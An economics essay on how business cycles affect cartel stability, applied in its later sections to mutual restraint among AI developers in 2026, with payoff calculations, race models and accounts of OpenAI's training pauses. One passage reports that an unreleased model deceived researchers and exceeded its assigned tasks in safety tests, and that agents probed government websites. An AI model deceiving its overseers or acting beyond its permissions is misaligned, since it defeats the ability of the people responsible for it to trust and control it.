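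These cartels had less reason to hide than illegal ones. They probably could not count on courts to enforce their agreements, so their members still had to be willing to comply. But they faced no fines, and firms that risk fines may behave differently.

García and colleagues studied illegal cartels, using the European Commission's decisions. Their main results concern manufacturing between 1997 and 2018, and they include only break-ups for internal reasons, such as those that preceded an investigation or began with a request for leniency. They related the number of cartels that formed and broke up each month to surveys of managers and to official production data. The survey figures are balances, meaning the percentage of managers who report an increase minus the percentage who report a decrease. Their estimates imply:

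| Change | New cartels | Break-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Balance for production over the past three months up 10 points | 43–62% more | 16–42% fewer |
| Balance for expected selling prices up 10 points | No significant effect | 46–65% more |
| Production index up 10 points | 21–39% fewer | Little or no significant effect |
| Production growth over the past year up 5 points | No significant effect | About 60% more |
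| One more cartel sanctioned that month | 42–47% fewer | 9–13% more |

The figures for new cartels fit Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory well. More cartels formed after recent growth, which may lead firms to expect more growth. Fewer formed at high levels of production, which make cheating more tempting, although this effect is not significant in every version of the estimates. But only 34 cartels in the sample formed during those 22 years.

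García and colleagues conclude that existing cartels, too, are weaker when business is doing badly, but their evidence is mixed. Break-ups were rarer when managers reported rising production, but more common when official figures showed strong growth over the past year. When the estimates include both measures, the effect of a typical rise in one almost cancels the effect of a typical rise in the other. Break-ups were also more common when managers expected to raise their prices, which often happens in a boom. In each version of the estimates, a joint test of all the variables falls well short of statistical significance.

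The results also depend on which cartels and years are included. When García and colleagues added construction, trade and transport, the managers' reports no longer had a significant effect on break-ups. For 1991 to 1996, they found that growth went with fewer new cartels and more break-ups, the opposite of their main results. But only five manufacturing cartels broke up for internal reasons in those years. An earlier version of the study, *When Are Cartels More Likely to Be Formed or Broken?* (García, Borrell and colleagues, 2017), used data up to 2012 and found that both new cartels and break-ups were more common in upturns.

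Cartels can both form and break up more often in booms. Suppose 20 cartels exist. In a boom, eight new ones form and four old ones break up. In a slump, two form and two break up. Existing cartels are twice as likely to fail in the boom, yet the total rises to 24, while in the slump it stays at 20. Someone who counts cartels would conclude that collusion does better in booms, while someone who studies how long they last would conclude that it does better in slumps.

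Other evidence on when cartels form is just as mixed. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect of the business cycle on the number of new cartels in their American data. They also note that in earlier case studies, cartels often formed when prices were falling, usually because new firms had entered or separate markets had merged rather than because demand was weak. Dick found that American export cartels were more likely to form in growing markets. Schmitt and Weder, by contrast, argued from the history of the Swiss dye industry that a slump can help firms with large specialised investments form a cartel, because it deters new competitors from paying the high cost of entry.

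### The cartels that nobody discovers

Except for the studies of legal cartels, all this evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught. If the authorities are more likely to catch some kinds of cartel than others, or to catch them at certain times, the samples will be misleading.

Suppose equal numbers of cartels break up in a slump and in a boom. If the authorities discover half of those that fail in the slump but a quarter of those that fail in the boom, the records will contain twice as many break-ups from the slump. Such a difference in detection is plausible, since a struggling firm may be keener to confess to avoid a fine. García and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias could make the effect of the business cycle look larger or smaller than it is.

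Whether a cartel is discovered also depends on how well it is working. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc faced prosecution over vitamins, it gave evidence about another cartel, in the feed additive methionine, in exchange for leniency. By then the methionine cartel had little effect on prices, because a large outside producer had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. If other firms behave similarly, failing cartels are overrepresented in the records.

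According to García and colleagues, Harrington and Wei showed in 2017 that the average lifetime of discovered cartels is an unbiased estimate for all cartels if every cartel is equally likely to collapse and equally likely to be discovered. If those chances differ between cartels, the average may be too high or too low. The starting dates are also uncertain, because they mark the earliest agreement that the authorities can prove.

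The bias is a particular problem for Khan and Strathearn, who used the number of antitrust cases to measure collusion. They found that between 1970 and 2016 the US Department of Justice filed more cases in expansions. A 1% rise in the ratio of corporate profits to national output went with 6% more filings, after allowing for how closely the department was monitoring firms. They concluded that firms collude more in expansions.

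But a case appears in the records when a cartel is caught, often years after it formed. If authorities learn about many cartels because they are breaking up, more cases in an expansion could mean that more cartels are failing. Profits are also a poor measure of the business cycle, because successful collusion raises them. Khan and Strathearn obtained a similar result using the official dates of American recessions, which avoids the problem with profits but not the problem with when cartels are caught.

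Not all studies find that enforcement rises in expansions. García and colleagues found that the European Commission opened more investigations when production was low, and they cite a 2001 study by Ghosal and Gallo that found American antitrust enforcement more active in downturns. García and colleagues suggest that cartels fall apart in recessions and their members then confess. Whatever the reason, the chance of discovery may change with the business cycle, and samples of discovered cartels are most misleading when it does.

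### Prices and margins across industries

Studies of prices and margins avoid this bias because they do not require anyone to have been caught, but the firms they study may not be colluding at all. In their 57 concentrated American industries, Domowitz and colleagues found an average price–cost margin of 29%, compared with 25% for producer-goods industries in general. They judged this closer to what firms would earn by competing in quantities than to what a monopolist would earn.

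They also found few signs of open price wars. They calculated that switching from full collusion to ordinary competition in quantities would cut prices by about 40% in a fairly typical concentrated industry. Yet among the 39 industries with the highest margins, only two ever had their prices fall by more than 20% relative to other manufactured goods. The data are annual, so they would miss a short war, and a war would cut prices by less if firms had been colluding only partially.

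The evidence from these 39 industries depends on whether one looks at prices or margins. Prices grew more slowly when factories were busier, which agrees with Rotemberg and Saloner. But a ten-point rise in capacity use also slowed growth in measured unit cost by about 6.4 points, and the firms passed on only part of the saving, so their measured margins rose. Part of that rise may only reflect fixed payrolls, which distort this measure.

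Galeotti and Schiantarelli (1998) allowed both current and expected demand to affect margins. In data on 19 American industrial sectors from 1949 to 1987, they found that margins were lower when current demand was high and higher when firms could expect demand to grow. Rotemberg and Woodford's principle predicts this pattern. The result also suggests that a study with only one measure of the business cycle may find no effect, because a boom often combines high current demand with expected growth.

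Studies of single industries mostly agree with one half of this pattern or the other. Gallet (1997) found that coordination in American steel between 1950 and 1988 was weakest when demand was high and imports were scarce. Evidence from American rayon in the 1930s supports the predictions that coordination is weakest when demand is high and when firms expect lower profits. In *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, Rosenbaum and Yang found support in American aluminium for Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction that prices and margins rise with expected demand. Scherer had offered steel, rayon and cement as evidence that slumps break collusion, but none of the three clearly supported him.

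The Chicago railway cartel of the 1880s is an exception. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed out that its worst price wars came in years of heavy traffic. When Ellison re-examined the weekly data in 1994, he found more support for Green and Porter. His estimates suggest that a price war was likely to follow when one railway's business was unexpectedly low, which secret price cuts by the others could have caused. The two readings are partly compatible, since a railway can lose business unexpectedly in a busy year, but Ellison's rests on much more data than Rotemberg and Saloner's comparison of seven harvests and winters.

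### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can control demand and observe every choice, so they do not have to infer collusion from prices or wait for the authorities to discover it. The subjects, usually students, act as firms and earn money according to their profits. An experiment cannot last forever, so researchers commonly end it after a random number of rounds. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, the next round's profits count for three quarters as much as this round's, as if δ were 0.75.

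Several experiments have confirmed that δ matters. Levenstein and Suslow cite Feinberg and Husted (1993), Dal Bó (2005) and Bruttel (2009). They also report that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) found people more likely to learn to collude when collusion was more profitable and there was a higher chance of another round. These results support the reasoning behind the interest-rate effect, though experiments usually vary the chance of another round by far more than interest rates vary.

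Feinberg and Snyder (2002) tested how falls in demand affect collusion. When the subjects could see that demand had fallen, they went on colluding about as well as before, but a fall they could not see undermined collusion. This strongly supports Green and Porter's explanation, because the experimenters changed only what the subjects knew.

Abbink and Brandts (2009) had pairs of subjects set prices while demand either grew or shrank steadily, with one path the reverse of the other. Customers bought a fixed amount up to a maximum price, so the subjects could easily see which price was best for both. In theory, collusion should be easier in the growing market. In the basic model, two firms need a δ of only 0.45 if demand grows by 10% each period, compared with 0.56 if it shrinks by 10%.

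The subjects did the opposite and colluded significantly more when the market was shrinking. Abbink and Brandts suggest that they became more disciplined because they expected profits to disappear rapidly. The subjects in the shrinking market may also have colluded more because they had the most to gain from cooperating in the first rounds, when they were still working out how to treat each other. Either way, people may not weigh future profits as firms do in the models. Haltiwanger and Harrington's firms calculate exactly what they will lose, but real managers may respond to a decline by trying harder to protect what remains.

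Pricing programs that learn by trial and error behaved more like the firms in the theory. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, patient programs (high δ) learned to charge more when demand was high, while impatient ones (low δ) learned to charge less. The theory predicts the same difference between patient and impatient firms when the monopoly price rises with demand.

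## Restraint among AI developers when a capability jump raises the prize

The sustainability condition applies to any group whose members each give something up as long as the others do too. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), were calling for such an arrangement in their own industry. A developer shows restraint when it forgoes or delays a training run, a release or a relaxation of safeguards that could bring it immediate profit. These developers would hold back to reduce the danger from AI, while a cartel holds back output to raise prices, but in both cases a rival may take the business that a member gives up.

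The calls to slow down followed a jump in what AI models could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that a model called Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer and that developers had to slow down.

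A jump in capability makes breaking restraint more tempting, because a more capable model is worth more to whoever releases it first. Whether restraint then fails depends on how the jump changes the developers' future payoffs.

### Four cases

Suppose two developers are both holding back. If one stops, it gains extra profit until the other responds. After that they race, and each is worse off in every period than if both had continued to hold back. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, a loss of 1 in every later period is equivalent to a loss of 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 today. The numbers in the table are only an illustration.

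| Case | Gain from breaking restraint now | Loss in each later period | Value of the future loss today | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| The jump triples only the immediate gain | 6 | 1 | 4 | No |
| The jump also triples the value of future restraint | 6 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| As above, with a 50% chance each period that a leader ends the contest | 6 | 3 | 2 | No |

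The second case, Rotemberg and Saloner's temporary peak, would arise if being first with a new model brought a large profit for a few months, until rivals caught up and the market returned to normal. In the third case, the whole market becomes permanently more valuable. Both sides of the condition triple, so restraint is as secure as before the jump.

In the fourth case, one developer may pull so far ahead that the contest ends. No mutual restraint would then be left to lose, so a developer should count future losses only if the contest continues. With a 0.5 chance of that each period, the effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the future loss is worth 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2. The size of the prize makes no difference here, because restraint would fail even without the jump, when the gain would be 2 and the future loss 0.67. With these numbers, restraint fails before or after the jump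 if the contest has more than a one-in-six chance of ending each period.

This calculation assumes that breaking restraint doesn't affect who wins. If it raises a developer's chance of winning, the temptation is larger. Suppose the contest has a 10% chance of ending each period, which puts the future loss from breaking restraint at 7.7. Restraint then holds if the gain from breaking it is 6. But if winning is worth 30 and breaking restraint raises a developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the gain rises by 3, to 9, and restraint fails.

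Developers worry that the contest could end through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The first developer to achieve it might become impossible to catch. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that this was not happening in fully autonomous form, although AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. If developers believe this breakthrough is near, they are in the fourth case even if current profits are modest. The effect is like an extreme version of the expected fall in demand in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model.

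### Shortages of money and computing power

The equivalent of a slump would be a period when developers earn little or struggle to raise money. Weak sales alone would not break restraint. If they halve both the immediate gain and the value of future restraint, the first case becomes a gain of 1 against a future value of 2, and restraint still holds. Fixed bills don't matter either, as long as the developer has to pay them whether or not it holds back.

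Bills do matter if the developer may go bankrupt. If it has a 25% chance of failing before the next period, its effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and future losses of 1 a period have a present value of only 1.5. In the first case, it would then break restraint for a gain of 2, even without a capability jump. The financially weak members of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied may have been in the same position.

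Even a developer that is growing quickly may depend on new investment. If investors will only fund companies that seem to be ahead, pausing could raise the developer's risk of failure.

Computing power limits developers much as kilns limit cement producers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026, heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A developer in that position has little to gain by attracting more customers. In the second case above, if it could serve only half of the extra demand, its gain would fall from 6 to 3, which is less than the future loss of 4.

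But as Fabra's model shows, limited capacity weakens the punishment too. If the rival is equally short of computing power and can do only half as much damage, the future loss falls to 2 and restraint fails again. A shortage therefore helps most when it affects the tempted developer but not those that would retaliate. It may also make a training pause cheaper, if the developer can use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

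### How AI restraint differs from collusion

A developer that rushes may release a model that causes harm, and then face lawsuits, lose customers or lose control of its own systems, whereas a cartel member that secretly sells more cement does not endanger its own factory. Safety is therefore partly in a developer's own interest, whatever its rivals do.

In the second case, breaking restraint brings a gain of 6 and a future loss of 4. Suppose that rushing also does the developer some expected damage of its own:

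| Expected damage to the developer itself | What it does |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Breaks restraint even if its rival is holding back |
| Between 2 and 6 | Holds back as long as its rival does |
| More than 6 | Holds back even if its rival races |

Only the middle row describes mutual restraint. A developer in the bottom row is just being careful, and the economics of collusion doesn't predict when that developer will stop. A jump in capability can move a developer up or down the table, because a model that can break into other companies' computers is both more valuable and more dangerous to its maker. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for a change of policy when Lehane wrote that it was now supporting some safety bills it had not endorsed before, after reconsidering them in light of the recent jump in capabilities.

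Amodei describes another private benefit, which is that responsible practices have drawn many people to Anthropic. When these recruits told the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, those companies usually became more interested in the practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which quotes these remarks, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI so that it can set the example, and that this encourages others to race. If so, the practice that spreads is careful racing rather than restraint.

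Training is also much harder to observe than sales. Rivals see a model when its developer releases it, but they may not know for months that a training run has begun. In the third case, restraint was secure because a developer that broke it would gain 6 and face future losses worth 12. If the rival takes two periods to notice instead of one, and nothing else changes, the developer gains 6 twice, worth 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8. Its losses start a period later, so they are worth only 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The gain now exceeds the loss, and restraint fails.

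Even a rival's new model would not prove that the rival had broken an agreement, because it might have obeyed every limit on training and found a more efficient method. Like the firms in Green and Porter's model, developers would then sometimes have to punish a rival that had done nothing wrong, or else let cheating go unpunished.

Developers also gain different amounts from restraint. A pause that freezes everyone's position helps the leader more than it helps a company hoping to overtake it. Suppose a jump gives each of two developers a gain of 6 from breaking restraint, but the leader would then lose 3 in each later period and the follower only 1. The leader's total future loss is 12 and the follower's is 4, so the follower breaks restraint. If the leader gave the follower something worth 0.5 in each period of restraint, perhaps access to technology or computing power, the follower's loss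 from breaking it would rise to 6, matching its gain, and the leader's would still be 10. The German cement cartel did not make such an adjustment for Readymix.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related criticism of Amodei. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both welcomed the proposal, but in principle even a company that intends to cheat would want its rivals to slow down. Public support for mutual restraint is therefore weak evidence that a company would practise it.

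The collapse of a cartel gives its customers lower prices, whereas the punishment for breaking restraint among AI developers is a race, which could endanger the public and the developers doing the punishing. Fear of such a race makes mutual restraint more valuable. In the second case, if the danger raised each developer's future loss from 1 to 2 a period, restraint would hold, because a developer would gain 6 by breaking it and lose 8. But the threat works only if the rival would really race after a breach, and a rival that considers racing too dangerous under any circumstances would not.

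Unlike cartels, developers can ask the state for help. A fine of 2 that was sure to be imposed would be enough to restore restraint in the second case, and so would a fine of 4 with a 50% chance of detection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, proposes measures of this type, combining collective action by developers with government interventions that change their incentives and make it easier to monitor and coordinate. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump agreed with China's President Xi to share information on AI dangers and then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, who could benefit from it much as outside producers benefit from a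 cartel.

Competition law may prevent developers from making any agreement. If rivals jointly delay a product, their customers lose something, and a court may not accept safety as a justification. The companies have asked for an exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable in one respect, since the meetings and shared data that would help developers coordinate on safety could also help them coordinate on prices. If each developer instead announced its own limits and watched what the others did, the arrangement would be closer to tacit collusion. That might be easier to defend in court, but developers would have to guess what their rivals consider a breach.

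### Models of AI races

Economists and computer scientists have modelled AI races directly, but their models usually exclude the possibility of lasting restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model. Several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

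Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That victory would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is how much each team minds losing. The chance of disaster is one minus that level. If e is 1, the chance is 60% with a lead of 0.4 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. If the lead is 0.4 but each team minds losing only half as much, the chance is 20%.

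A jump in capability can make this race safer if it widens the leader's lead, which gives the leader more room for precautions, or more dangerous if it helps a follower catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In a repeated game, however, that knowledge can help developers enforce restraint. Publishing capability figures could therefore do harm if developers are already racing and have no agreement to enforce.

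In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues modelled a race to develop AI over many rounds. A team that skips precautions works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. If the race is short enough that only the final prize matters, two careful teams do better than two careless ones when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But if teams tend to copy whoever is doing better, careful behaviour prevails only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

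For example, suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast. Both teams would be better off taking precautions if the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but they tend to take them only if it exceeds 78%. Between those figures, they tend to race even though it leaves both worse off. Retaliation does not help much in a short race, because a careless team may win before its rival can respond. The fourth case above has the same problem.

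### What developers' own rules say about rivals

Some developers' safety policies take account of how rivals behave. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written partly for European law, says the company will continue to use the Preparedness Framework.

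Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because the extra risk Anthropic caused would then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

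These clauses make restraint conditional, as the theory requires, but they work poorly as threats. A cartel member that cheats loses money when the others cut their prices, but a developer that releases an unsafe model may lose nothing when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards, unless that makes OpenAI's products more competitive. The clauses mostly protect the company that wrote them from falling behind. They could also lead developers to relax their safeguards one after another, because each may cite another's decision as its reason to do the same.

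Lehane's statement of September 2026 is less conditional. It says OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires, and does not make this depend on what rivals do. A developer that follows such a rule belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it did not release

OpenAI held back several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause came after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

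The pause did not extend to releases. OpenAI launched Astra in early September, just after placing it in its highest category of cyber risk, although it said it had added stronger safeguards. Two related models, Sol and Luna, followed later that month.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. Condon reported on 26 September that OpenAI had decided on the pause the day before, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The two accounts differ by five days on when the pause began, even though OpenAI wanted people to know about it. Rivals would find it harder still to date a training run that a developer wanted to hide.

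On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help, but that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

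Shelving the model was a sacrifice, but a small one compared with the slowdown Amodei was asking for, because OpenAI could keep selling the three models it had launched that month.

These episodes do not test Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, because OpenAI acted alone. They seem to contradict it because OpenAI held back just when a jump had made its models more valuable. But OpenAI paused after failures in its own systems and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which does not depend on what anyone else was doing. A rival that released a new model in the meantime would have broken no agreement, so OpenAI would have had nothing to punish.

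OpenAI says the models were not safe enough, and the events are consistent with that explanation. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might have embarrassed or harmed the company, so the net gain may have been small or negative. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month, which would have limited how many new customers a better model could bring in. Either reason could lead a developer to hold back even if it did not expect its rivals to do the same.

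OpenAI wanted more than unilateral caution. On 9 September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described its position in their headline, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and that agreement might be difficult to reach. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing AI did not mean stopping innovation.

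Testing the theory would require developers that hold back because others do, and that can detect and respond to a breach. Researchers could then check whether the arrangement failed after a capability jump, and whether it failed more often when developers expected the contest to end soon. By early December 2026 the industry had proposed such arrangements, but none of the episodes above shows one in operation.

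### Proposals for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most specific proposal in November. Developers would adopt common limits on their models' capability and would promise not to cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

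On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind, and said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Developers therefore cannot compare the gain from crossing a limit with the punishment, because neither the limit nor the punishment has been set.

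Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later and can make a model much more capable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports Kaplan's figures for four older OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's own index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

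A developer could also evade the limit with little effort by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. Readymix's false output reports served the same purpose. This kind of evasion undermines restraint more than slow detection does, because rivals might never learn of the breach.

Finally, a limit on the first stage of training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Cartels have a milder version of this problem. By Offer's account, American carmakers competed in styling instead of price. Customers could enjoy the new designs, but a limit that pushed AI developers towards a riskier method could leave everyone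 worse off than no limit.

Kaplan suggested also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. More measures would make it harder for developers to evade a limit, but would also give them more to disagree about. Cartel members quarrel even when they have only one price or output figure to check. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document the safety of each large reinforcement learning run before continuing it, which would cover the stage that a limit on loss misses.

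The exchange produced one small act of cooperation. Pachocki had published OpenAI's loss figures even though, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Kaplan responded "in kind" by publishing Anthropic's. Each company gave up some secrecy, and Anthropic did so because OpenAI had gone first. But neither company delayed a model, and disclosing past results is a much smaller sacrifice than forgoing future ones.

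In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) preferred to put the main requirements into law. The proposals include independent testing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Evaluators inside a company could detect a breach long before a release revealed it. In the earlier example, that would cut the detection delay from two periods to one and make restraint hold again.

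An effective speed limit could do more, because it would reduce the chance that one developer suddenly wins. In the fourth case, restraint failed because the contest had a 50% chance of ending in each period. If a speed limit cut that chance to 10%, the future loss would be worth 7.7 instead of 2. That is more than the gain of 6, so developers would again have a reason to hold back in other ways. They would still have to obey the speed limit itself. The threat of retaliation alone would be least likely to make them do so when a decisive breakthrough was close, so the law would have to impose a penalty that did not depend on the contest continuing.
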